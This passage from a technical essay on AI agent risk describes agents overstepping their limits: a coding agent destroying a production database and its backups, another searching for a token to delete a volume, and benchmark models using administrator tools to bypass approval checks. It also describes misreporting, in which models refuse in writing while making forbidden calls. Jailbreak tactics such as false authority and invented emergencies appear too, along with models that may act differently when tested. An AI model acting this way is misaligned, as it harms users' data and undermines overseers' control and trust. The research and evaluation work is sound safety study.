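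Grigorev had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build duplicates of systems that already existed. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over the files from his old computer. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then ran the destroy command. Because the old file was in place, the command removed the database and everything else behind his course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, instead of the duplicates. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

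The agent could reach the course platform because Grigorev had put a new website on the same infrastructure, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate. The automatic backups disappeared along with the database, but Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

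In both cases, one permission covered both the live data and the backups the owner could access. A backup reduces the cost of a deletion only if the same action cannot also delete the backup. Suppose a database is worth $1 million, restoring it from an independent backup costs $2,000, and an agent deletes it once in 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is 20 cents per task. If the agent's permission also covers the backup, and no other copy exists, the expected loss is $100 per task, even though the agent behaves as before.

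Neither incident shows how often such harm occurs, because nobody has counted the comparable tasks that ended well. Both agents also played a somewhat more active part than "unchanged actions" implies. One replaced the state file that determined what its command would destroy, and the other searched for a token that would let it delete a volume.

### Do agents choose more power than a task needs?

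The computer security principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, requires that a program or user have only the authority its task needs. An operator can enforce this by withholding tools and permissions, but an agent left with several tools may still pick one that is more powerful than necessary.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges, such as administrator access or the ability to skip approval checks. AI judges and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself, so no agent needed a higher-privilege one.

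The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool would succeed. The powerful tools worked on the first call. The agent had five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted its choice as over-privileged if it called a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. In one scenario, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. It tried an ordinary enrolment tool and got a message that the service was briefly unavailable. It then used an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints and forced the enrolment through.

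Six of the eleven models in the main comparison made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures seemed to make these choices much more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

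Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one small model, it cut the score on a test of harmful agent behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In another, they fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A good result on harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will use its permissions in an innocent task. Training models to use the least privilege a task requires worked better, and reduced over-privileged choices to 27% in Qwen3-8B.

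In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and, for three smaller models only, added a control in which every tool worked the first time. Without failures, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of scenarios. With failures, it made an over-privileged choice in 63.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8.1% and 56.6%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9% in both, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. For the two Qwen models, a test environment with reliable tools would therefore badly underestimate how often they choose over-privileged tools when tools fail.

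Parkinson and colleagues also noticed that the benchmark's measure does not count a call to a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second call to any of those would have worked. They therefore recorded whether an agent used a powerful tool at any point. They also tested whether it helps to label each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, with or without an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry first.

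| Model | Powerful tool too early: no labels | Too early: labels | Powerful tool at any point: no labels | At any point: labels | At any point: labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
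| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. A typical agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool. The instruction helped more because it told agents to retry. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figures are low throughout partly because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. Without labels or the instruction, it completed only 19.9% of tasks.

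The labels worked because they gave information about privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues instead added a typical response time to each tool's description, no model made significantly fewer over-privileged choices, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Apparently harmless changes to a tool description can therefore shift a policy's choices. Results can also differ widely for the same model on the same scenarios. Yang and colleagues had measured a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, more than four times the rate Parkinson and colleagues later found. The two teams ordered the tools differently and ran the model differently, among other things, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

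Both studies used simulated tools and scripted failures, and counted agents' choices rather than any resulting damage. Their scenarios also favour escalation, since the ordinary tools always fail at first and the powerful ones never fail. Neither study tested the newer models involved in Anthropic's incidents. The benchmarks still complement the incidents, because they measure how often agents choose excess authority, while the incidents give examples of the harm it can cause.

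### How permission changes both cost and choice

A powerful new tool changes the model's input, as the payments tool did, and gives the policy an action that did not exist in the tests. Refusals also affect the agent's next step, because a blocked call returns an error and the agent has to try something else, whereas it carries on after a successful call. Some permissions leave the input unchanged at first, like the open connection in Anthropic's exercises or the token in PocketOS's files. These permissions make certain actions more harmful immediately, and begin to change the agent's choices once it finds them.

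To see how the damage from a mistake combines with the choice of tool, suppose an agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks, whichever tool it uses. Each mistake damages one record with an ordinary tool and 1,000 records with a powerful one. The table uses the rates at which Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool at any point in a task, and assumes that it did the whole task with that tool. The last column gives the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this agent as its reference policy.

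| Setting | Tasks done with a powerful tool | Expected records damaged per 1,000 tasks | Limit for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| Powerful tools added, everything works | 6.1% | 62 | 620 |
| Powerful tools added, ordinary tools fail at first | 87.7% | 877 | 8,770 |

The agent is no more prone to mistakes in the last row than in the first. Adding the powerful tools increases harm only because the agent sometimes chooses them and its mistakes with them do more damage.

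In the middle row, a quantilizer could get very close to its limit without making more mistakes. It can use powerful tools ten times as often as the reference policy, in 61% of tasks instead of 6.1%, and that alone would damage about 610 records. A goal that rewards finishing quickly would lead it to use these tools more often whenever they are faster or more reliable. An operator who withholds them can keep the first row's figures without new tests, provided the agent cannot get the same access elsewhere, such as from a forgotten file.

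## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse when it has tools?

Developers often test a language model's safety by measuring how many harmful requests it refuses in conversation. When an operator later adds tools, the model also receives tool descriptions, which the chat tests did not cover, so it may refuse less often.

Researchers who compared models with and without tools in 2026 generally found that models refused less often when they had tools. The drop in refusal rate ranged from about 2 percentage points in GPT-5.4 to 84 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, although the two figures come from different kinds of test.

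### Written refusals alongside forbidden calls

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools with access to protected data, such as patient records and school files. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each of six regulated fields, seven scenarios pushed the model to retrieve data it should not access. Most used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, such as a false claim of authority or an invented emergency. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, determined which tool calls were forbidden.

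The main measure counts runs in which the model made a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and contained no protected data. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also queried the clinical database and exported a document with forbidden settings.

Each scenario ran under three sets of standing instructions. The neutral set described the model's role and told it to use the available tools. The safety-reinforced set also told it to check authorisation before any call and explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The third set encouraged it to call tools proactively. Even under the safety-reinforced instructions, about 5% of runs (219 of some 4,500) contained both a written refusal and a forbidden call, and all six models produced such cases.

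The instructions had a large effect on forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 made at least one in 84% of runs when the instructions encouraged tool use and in 27% when they stressed safety, a spread of 57 percentage points. Claude had the smallest spread, 21 points, from 26% down to 5%. DeepSeek was the exception. Encouragement reduced its forbidden calls, and it used tools less overall, averaging 1.8 calls per run instead of 3.4.

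The reliability of written refusals also varied. Under the tool-encouraging instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in writing. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, Claude did so in 1% of such runs.

These results show that a monitor cannot rely on an agent's closing message, but they do not show that tools changed the models' behaviour, because the models had tools in every run and there is no chat-only rate for comparison. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message after the last tool call, so a model may have fetched the data before it noticed the problem and declined to pass the data on. In that case the query was still a violation, but the refusal prevented a leak.

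Claude's low rate could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to use tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. When it did make a call, 76% of those runs included a forbidden one, compared with 85% to 89% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and is not much better at judging which calls are safe. But nearly every scenario asked for forbidden data, so making no call was usually the right response. In most of the fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so runs with calls were mostly failures by definition. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know how readily Claude uses the same tools for legitimate requests.

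### The same requests with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing chat condition. It tests five open models on 768 requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request appears as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure or a jailbreak, for a total of 2,304 prompts. Twenty coded rules detect forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving out a required approval.

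Their measure, conditioned divergence, considers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary phrasing, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. Dividing by the number of refused requests keeps a model from scoring high just because it seldom refuses.

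The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on the harmful requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
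| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, unsafe calls were less common on requests that the model had refused in chat, so a chat refusal partly predicts what the model will do with tools. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower.

Chat refusal rates work less well for comparing models. Qwen refused more often than Command-R, but its conditioned divergence was about five times as high. Command-R's divergence was low partly because it made few tool calls. It made calls on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests, it made calls 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

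Pressure in the prompt raised conditioned divergence to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral but had no such effect on the other three models. Safety instructions lowered divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. In one of the contradictions that Cartagena and Teixeira counted, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's record without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do so, but in the same turn it retrieved the record, including protected health information.

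Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by differences in wording. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts are worded for tool use and often name the tool to call, so some of the difference in results may come from the wording. Conditioned divergence also doesn't account for ordinary variation in refusals. A model that refuses one phrasing of a request in chat may answer another, and a fair baseline would count how often that happens without tools.

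### A refusal signal inside the models

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the five models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the space of these numbers. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless chat prompts from its average on harmful ones. A new prompt's refusal signal is how strongly its activations point in that direction.

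Adding tools weakened the signal in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls or only predicts them, Gupta and colleagues reset the signal in each tool run to its level on the matching chat prompt. The reset removed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R, which suggests that the weak signal does not explain all of them. It removed 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had few unsafe calls to begin with. Usually the model stopped calling a tool rather than making a safer call, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal thus seems to affect whether a model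 acts more than how safely it acts.

This limits its use as a control. In Qwen, the strongest boost that still left the output coherent cut the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe calls from 54% to 24%. It also cut tool use on harmless prompts from 66% to 48%.

There is some doubt about what the direction represents, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, the opposite of what its name suggests. Llama's results are also less reliable than the others, because its unsafe-call rate was 29% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in the internal experiments, which used smaller samples.

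### Attempted and completed violations

A forbidden tool call does harm only if it takes effect. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempted violations separately from completed ones in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. Across 1,500 runs, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled requests under three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations go through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them.

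Some users described the transfer as an internal correction, claimed authority or pleaded an emergency, and some requests required arithmetic. None of the requests was a jailbreak. In one example, the user asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused because the amount was over the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, and with the blocking tool, it tried to send the full $2,000.

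With tools, Llama attempted or completed a violation in 85% of the runs that presented the transfer as an internal matter, and Mistral did so in 76%. For baseline requests, the rates were 63% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. For emergency requests, they were 12% for Llama and 18% for Mistral.

The paper's abstract contrasts these figures with perfect compliance by both models without tools, but its results section reports perfect compliance only for Llama. Without tools, Mistral's answers violated the policy in 18% of arithmetic requests, 18% of emergencies and 2% of appeals to authority. Its violation rate for emergencies was therefore the same with and without tools.

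Even Llama's rise from zero to 85% compares two different measures, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The text-only condition could measure only bad advice or bad intentions. Yu and colleagues show that these models often break a spending rule when they can act, but did not measure how much of that behaviour the tools caused.

A separate problem with their comparison is that the gap between attempts and effects may result from using the blocking tool in half of the runs. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report that the model attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, and conclude that blocking hid about half of the violations. But the permissive tool blocked nothing, so every attempt with it should have succeeded. The figures cover 100 runs, apparently 50 with each tool. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of each 50, there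 would be 82 attempts, of which only the 41 with the permissive tool took effect, matching the reported percentages.

The distinction between attempted and completed violations matters for harm estimates because the completion rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the share of attempts that get through. If an agent attempts a violation in 82% of runs and a filter stops 99% of these attempts, 0.82% of runs end in a completed violation. If a different filter stops only half of them, 41% of runs do, which is fifty times as many, even though the agent behaves the same way. An operator who knows only the completion rate cannot predict this increase.

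Cartagena and Teixeira provide better evidence that blocking can reduce harm without changing what a model attempts. In a third of their runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed protected data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with this software as without it, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. Under neutral instructions, the software reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed protected data by 6 points (Claude) to 31 points (GLM).

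### Separating the tools from the wording

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of tools. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tasks for testing agents, and kept each request unchanged while varying the instructions and tools that came with it. One condition added instructions that encouraged tool use but provided no tools. Another showed the model the tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose. The last provided the tools and told the model to call one. They averaged over three wordings of the added instructions to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

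| Model | Refusals in chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
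| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Agent-style instructions alone had little effect on refusals in most models. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for prose, and ordering the models to call a tool lowered refusals further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

This is good evidence that the presence of tools matters, but the comparison isn't perfect. An AI model judged the chat replies, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues scored the tool conditions by checking for calls to the relevant functions. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so models that reason before acting may respond differently.

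The models still recognised harmful requests when they had tools. A measure that Rodríguez and colleagues derived from chat activations could separate harmful from harmless tool prompts, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But when two prompts scored as equally harmful on this measure, the models were less likely to refuse the one with tools. A developer who confirms that a model recognises a harmful request therefore can't assume that the model will refuse it.

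The format of the tool descriptions may be part of the cause. Operators usually supply them as structured data, with nested fields and labelled input types. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% in an agent format. The paper also measures how well a refusal signal similar to the one Gupta and colleagues used separated harmful from harmless requests. The signal's AUC was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with structured tool descriptions, but 0.89 when the same information was in plain text. When nonsense replaced the meaningful words but the structure stayed the same, the AUC was 0.78, so the structure seems to matter more than the content. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

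Pan and colleagues also had four models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it. On average, the models then refused 45% of harmful requests when the judging step used structured descriptions and 71% when it used plain text. But GPT-5.4-mini refused less often with plain text, at 57% compared with 66% with structured descriptions.

### Current frontier models

Many of the largest drops come from small or old models. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested newer ones on harmful requests that combine text with an image, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The tools let a model zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. Averaged over three benchmarks, the tools raised the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse:

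| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |

Takehi and colleagues also tested the effect of prompt wording by giving five proprietary models a short or a structured prompt, with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with the short prompt and 4.2 with the structured one, while changing the prompt shifted it by at most half a point. The tools' output seemed to matter little, since models failed to refuse about 34% of requests whether their zoom tool worked or just returned the original image.

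The gap was therefore small in three leading models, though not zero. On one of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4's failures rose only from 18.2% to 19.0%. But recent models can still have a large gap. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33% of requests in its ordinary mode and 48% with its built-in image tools.

These experiments used harmless tools and scored the final written answer. They show that using tools can weaken refusals in text, but not how often the same models would make a forbidden transfer or open a protected file. Pan and colleagues tested models with tools on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the smaller versions in their families, refused only about 39% and 40% of the harmful requests. Pan and colleagues don't report chat refusal rates for these two models, so the size of any gap is unknown.

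Developers can also improve a model's refusals during tool use without improving its refusals in chat. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 handled potentially harmful requests about as well overall as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably. It also refused legitimate requests there more often. An evaluator who compared the two models only in conversation would have missed both changes.

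### What a chat refusal rate can tell an evaluator

A chat refusal rate is direct evidence about a chatbot that receives similar requests under similar instructions. Different instructions can change how a model responds. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions used on its claude.ai website.

For an agent, the refusal rate in chat is weaker evidence, and it can lead an evaluator to choose the model that refuses less often when it has tools. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B refused 97% of harmful requests in chat and Gemma-4-12B refused 94%. When the instructions told them to call a tool, Qwen refused 30% and Gemma 78%.

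However, training a model to refuse in chat can partly carry over to its tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In models that still used tools normally for harmless requests, this training also reduced, but did not eliminate, tool calls on harmful ones.

Counting tool calls can also mislead. Before that training, Nawal and colleagues gave seven models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of the requests overall. Across the seven models, about a third of the calls made on harmful requests came with a written refusal. Evaluators therefore need to check both the calls and the text, and to test the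 agent with the tools and instructions it will have in deployment. Even then, a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

If a developer uses a chat harm rate for an agent, a quantilizer's limit on harm will be wrong by the same factor as the rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and every harmful request that the reference policy fails to refuse does the same harm. If the policy is Llama-3.1-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues' figures give a harm rate of about 0.006% in chat and 0.09% with tools. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the limit on the harm rate rises from 0.6% to 9%, about fifteen times as high. For GPT-5.4, Takehi and colleagues' figures would raise the limit only from about 1.5% to 1.7%. A developer with only chat tests could not have known which increase to expect.

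## What do longer tasks and heavier use do to a small chance of harm?

Even if an agent's tools, permissions and types of users stay the same, it can do more harm by taking more actions. It takes more actions when more people use it, or when an operator gives it longer tasks, with more steps before a person checks or resets it. Longer tasks can also raise the chance of harm at each step.

### Repeating a small risk

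If each step has a probability p of a harmful action and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 0.1% over 10 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. The average number of harmful actions is np, which is 0.001, 0.1 and 1 for these three task lengths.

Correlation between steps changes the chance of at least one harmful action in a task, even if the average number of harmful actions stays the same. Suppose an agent is confused by 1% of tasks, does harm at 1% of the steps in those tasks, and never does harm in other tasks. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000 per step. But only about 1% of 1,000-step tasks include any harm, compared with 9.5% if the steps were independent, because the harmful actions cluster in the confusing tasks, at about ten per task.

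Clustering matters when the damage is irreversible. If every mistake costs $100 to repair, a 10,000-step task leads to an average of $100 in repairs, whether or not the mistakes cluster. But if a mistake destroys a $1 million database that nobody can restore, later mistakes add no loss. The expected loss over the task is then about $632,000 if the steps are independent, but only about $10,000 if all the mistakes fall in the 1% of tasks that are confusing.

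Dividing the work into shorter tasks does not by itself reduce the total risk. If the steps are independent, a hundred tasks of 100 steps have the same 63% chance of harm as one task of 10,000 steps. Checks between tasks help only if the person checking can repair the damage or stop one mistake from leading to others.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version of the formula that does not assume independence. They count opportunities, which are moments when a violation is possible, such as a deletion. Suppose that an agent that has not yet broken a rule has a probability of at least ε of breaking it at the next opportunity, whatever has happened so far. Then at most a fraction 1 − ε of the safe runs stay safe at each opportunity, so the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A task of 10,000 steps may have only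 20 opportunities.

This formula does not apply if the risk shrinks over time. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and is divided by the square of the number of opportunities so far, the total chance of a violation never exceeds about 0.016%. Shen and colleagues also show that a violation is certain eventually if the lower limits on the risk at each opportunity add up to infinity, but this can take extremely long. A risk of 1 in 10,000 divided by the number of opportunities so far meets their condition, but the chance of a violation within a trillion opportunities is about 0.3%.

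A real agent's risk depends heavily on its task and on what it has already done. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks, averaging 8.3 steps per run. They assigned each step one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimated how often the agent moved between levels. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance was below 5% from every level.

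Overall, 52% of the runs included a violation, but no type of task had a rate close to that. The rates were 100% for research and communication, 80% for data handling, 4% for system administration and 3% for debugging. A harm rate from a mixture of tasks would therefore be a poor starting point for these calculations. The steps also weren't independent, since Dhodapkar and Pishori could predict the next risk level correctly 75% of the time from the current level and 84% of the time from the last three.

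However, their labels reflected which tools the agent used and which files it read, but not what it wrote, so an email with all the confidential details removed could still count as a leak. This may explain part of the 100% rate, since communication tasks often require sending something. They also conclude that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows largely from their model, in which data exposure and tool use can never fall and a violation is permanent.

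### When one mistake leads to another

A mistake can put an agent in a situation that the tests never covered, where its chance of doing harm may be much higher. Researchers first analysed this problem in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

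Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. At each step, the system has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action in the kinds of situations the driver encountered. One such mistake takes the car to the edge of the road, where the careful driver never went, so the recordings don't show how to steer back. In the worst case, the system then acts wrongly at every remaining step. The expected number of wrong steps in a T-step task is then roughly εT²/2, as long as that number is small compared with T.

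Ross and Bagnell's theorem limits the extra cost to εT² when no step can cost more than 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost grows quadratically in some problems. The table uses ε = 1 in 10,000 and independent first mistakes.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected wrong actions if mistakes stay separate | Expected wrong actions if the first mistake spoils every later step |
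|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | about 3,700 |

A harm estimate can miss the effects of an agent's own mistakes when testers check its next action after a series of steps taken by careful people, which don't include those mistakes. If testers let the agent run for the full length of the task, they will see some of the situations its mistakes create, but a ten-step test can't show them what it does at step 500.

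Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce the compounding of errors. The system first learns from the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the existing data, retrain the system on the combined data, and repeat. In the driving example, the system would reach the edge of the road during training, and the expert would show it how to steer back.

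The resulting limit on extra cost is about uTε, where T is the horizon, ε is the error rate in situations that the system itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is constant, the limit grows in proportion to T. If an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, even an expert may be unable to continue the task, so u can be as large as T and the limit can again grow with the square of T. DAgger also requires an expert who can label many new situations.

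### Does the horizon penalty always apply?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation from recordings is often less sensitive to the horizon than this. Older analyses usually count how often the learner picks a different action from the expert. Foster and colleagues instead train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which is −ln(p) when the learner gave probability p to the expert's action. Developers commonly use this loss to train language models to predict text.

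The logarithmic loss adds up over a whole run. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, a low total means the learner is unlikely to depart from the expert anywhere in the run, and errors can compound only after a first departure.

For a deterministic expert, the older limit on total error is proportional to RT/n and the new one to R/n, where R is the range of possible total rewards for a task, T is the number of steps, and n is the number of recorded runs. If each step can add at most one unit of loss, then R = T, and a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many recordings to keep the same limit on error under the older result, but only ten times as many under the new one. If the total loss has a fixed ceiling, such as the value of a single database, the new limit does not depend on the number of steps.

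The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses one policy throughout, not a separate one for each step. The recordings must also cover the full task, so a thousand ten-step recordings do not guarantee good behaviour over 1,000 steps. If the expert randomises and losses build up step by step, the number of recordings needed generally grows quadratically with task length, although a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes can make the growth linear again.

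That last case is relevant to quantilizers, whose reference policy has to randomise because a deterministic one would leave only one action to choose from.

Foster and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They scaled rewards so that longer tasks did not have larger totals. As tasks grew longer, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same on the robot and shrank slightly in the game. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. So compounding is a real risk but does not happen in every long task, and the quadratic limit is a worst case.

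### Choosing a plan or choosing each step

A quantilizer can choose once among complete plans or make a new choice at every step. If it chooses once, no complete plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Carey used this approach for multi-step games, treating an entire policy for playing the game as one action.

If the system quantilizes every step, each action can become up to 1/q times as likely in its situation. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely:

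| Steps | Limit on the increase: one choice of plan, q = 0.1 | Limit on the increase: a choice at every step, q = 0.1 | q needed at every step to keep the limit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.98 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the large limits in the middle of the table guarantee nothing. To keep the limit at 10 over 20 steps, the system can discard only the lowest-scoring 11% of the reference policy's probability at each step, which leaves little room to improve on that policy.

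Even in a three-step task, quantilizing each step can make harm much more likely than quantilizing whole plans. Suppose a reference policy searches unrelated files for a password in 10% of tasks, uses the password on the live system in 10% of those, and then deletes a storage volume in 1% of those. The whole sequence happens in 1 task out of 10,000. If these actions all score well, a system that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 may search for and use the password in every task, and delete the volume in 10% of tasks. A system that quantilizes whole plans with the same q can complete the sequence in at most 0.1% of tasks.

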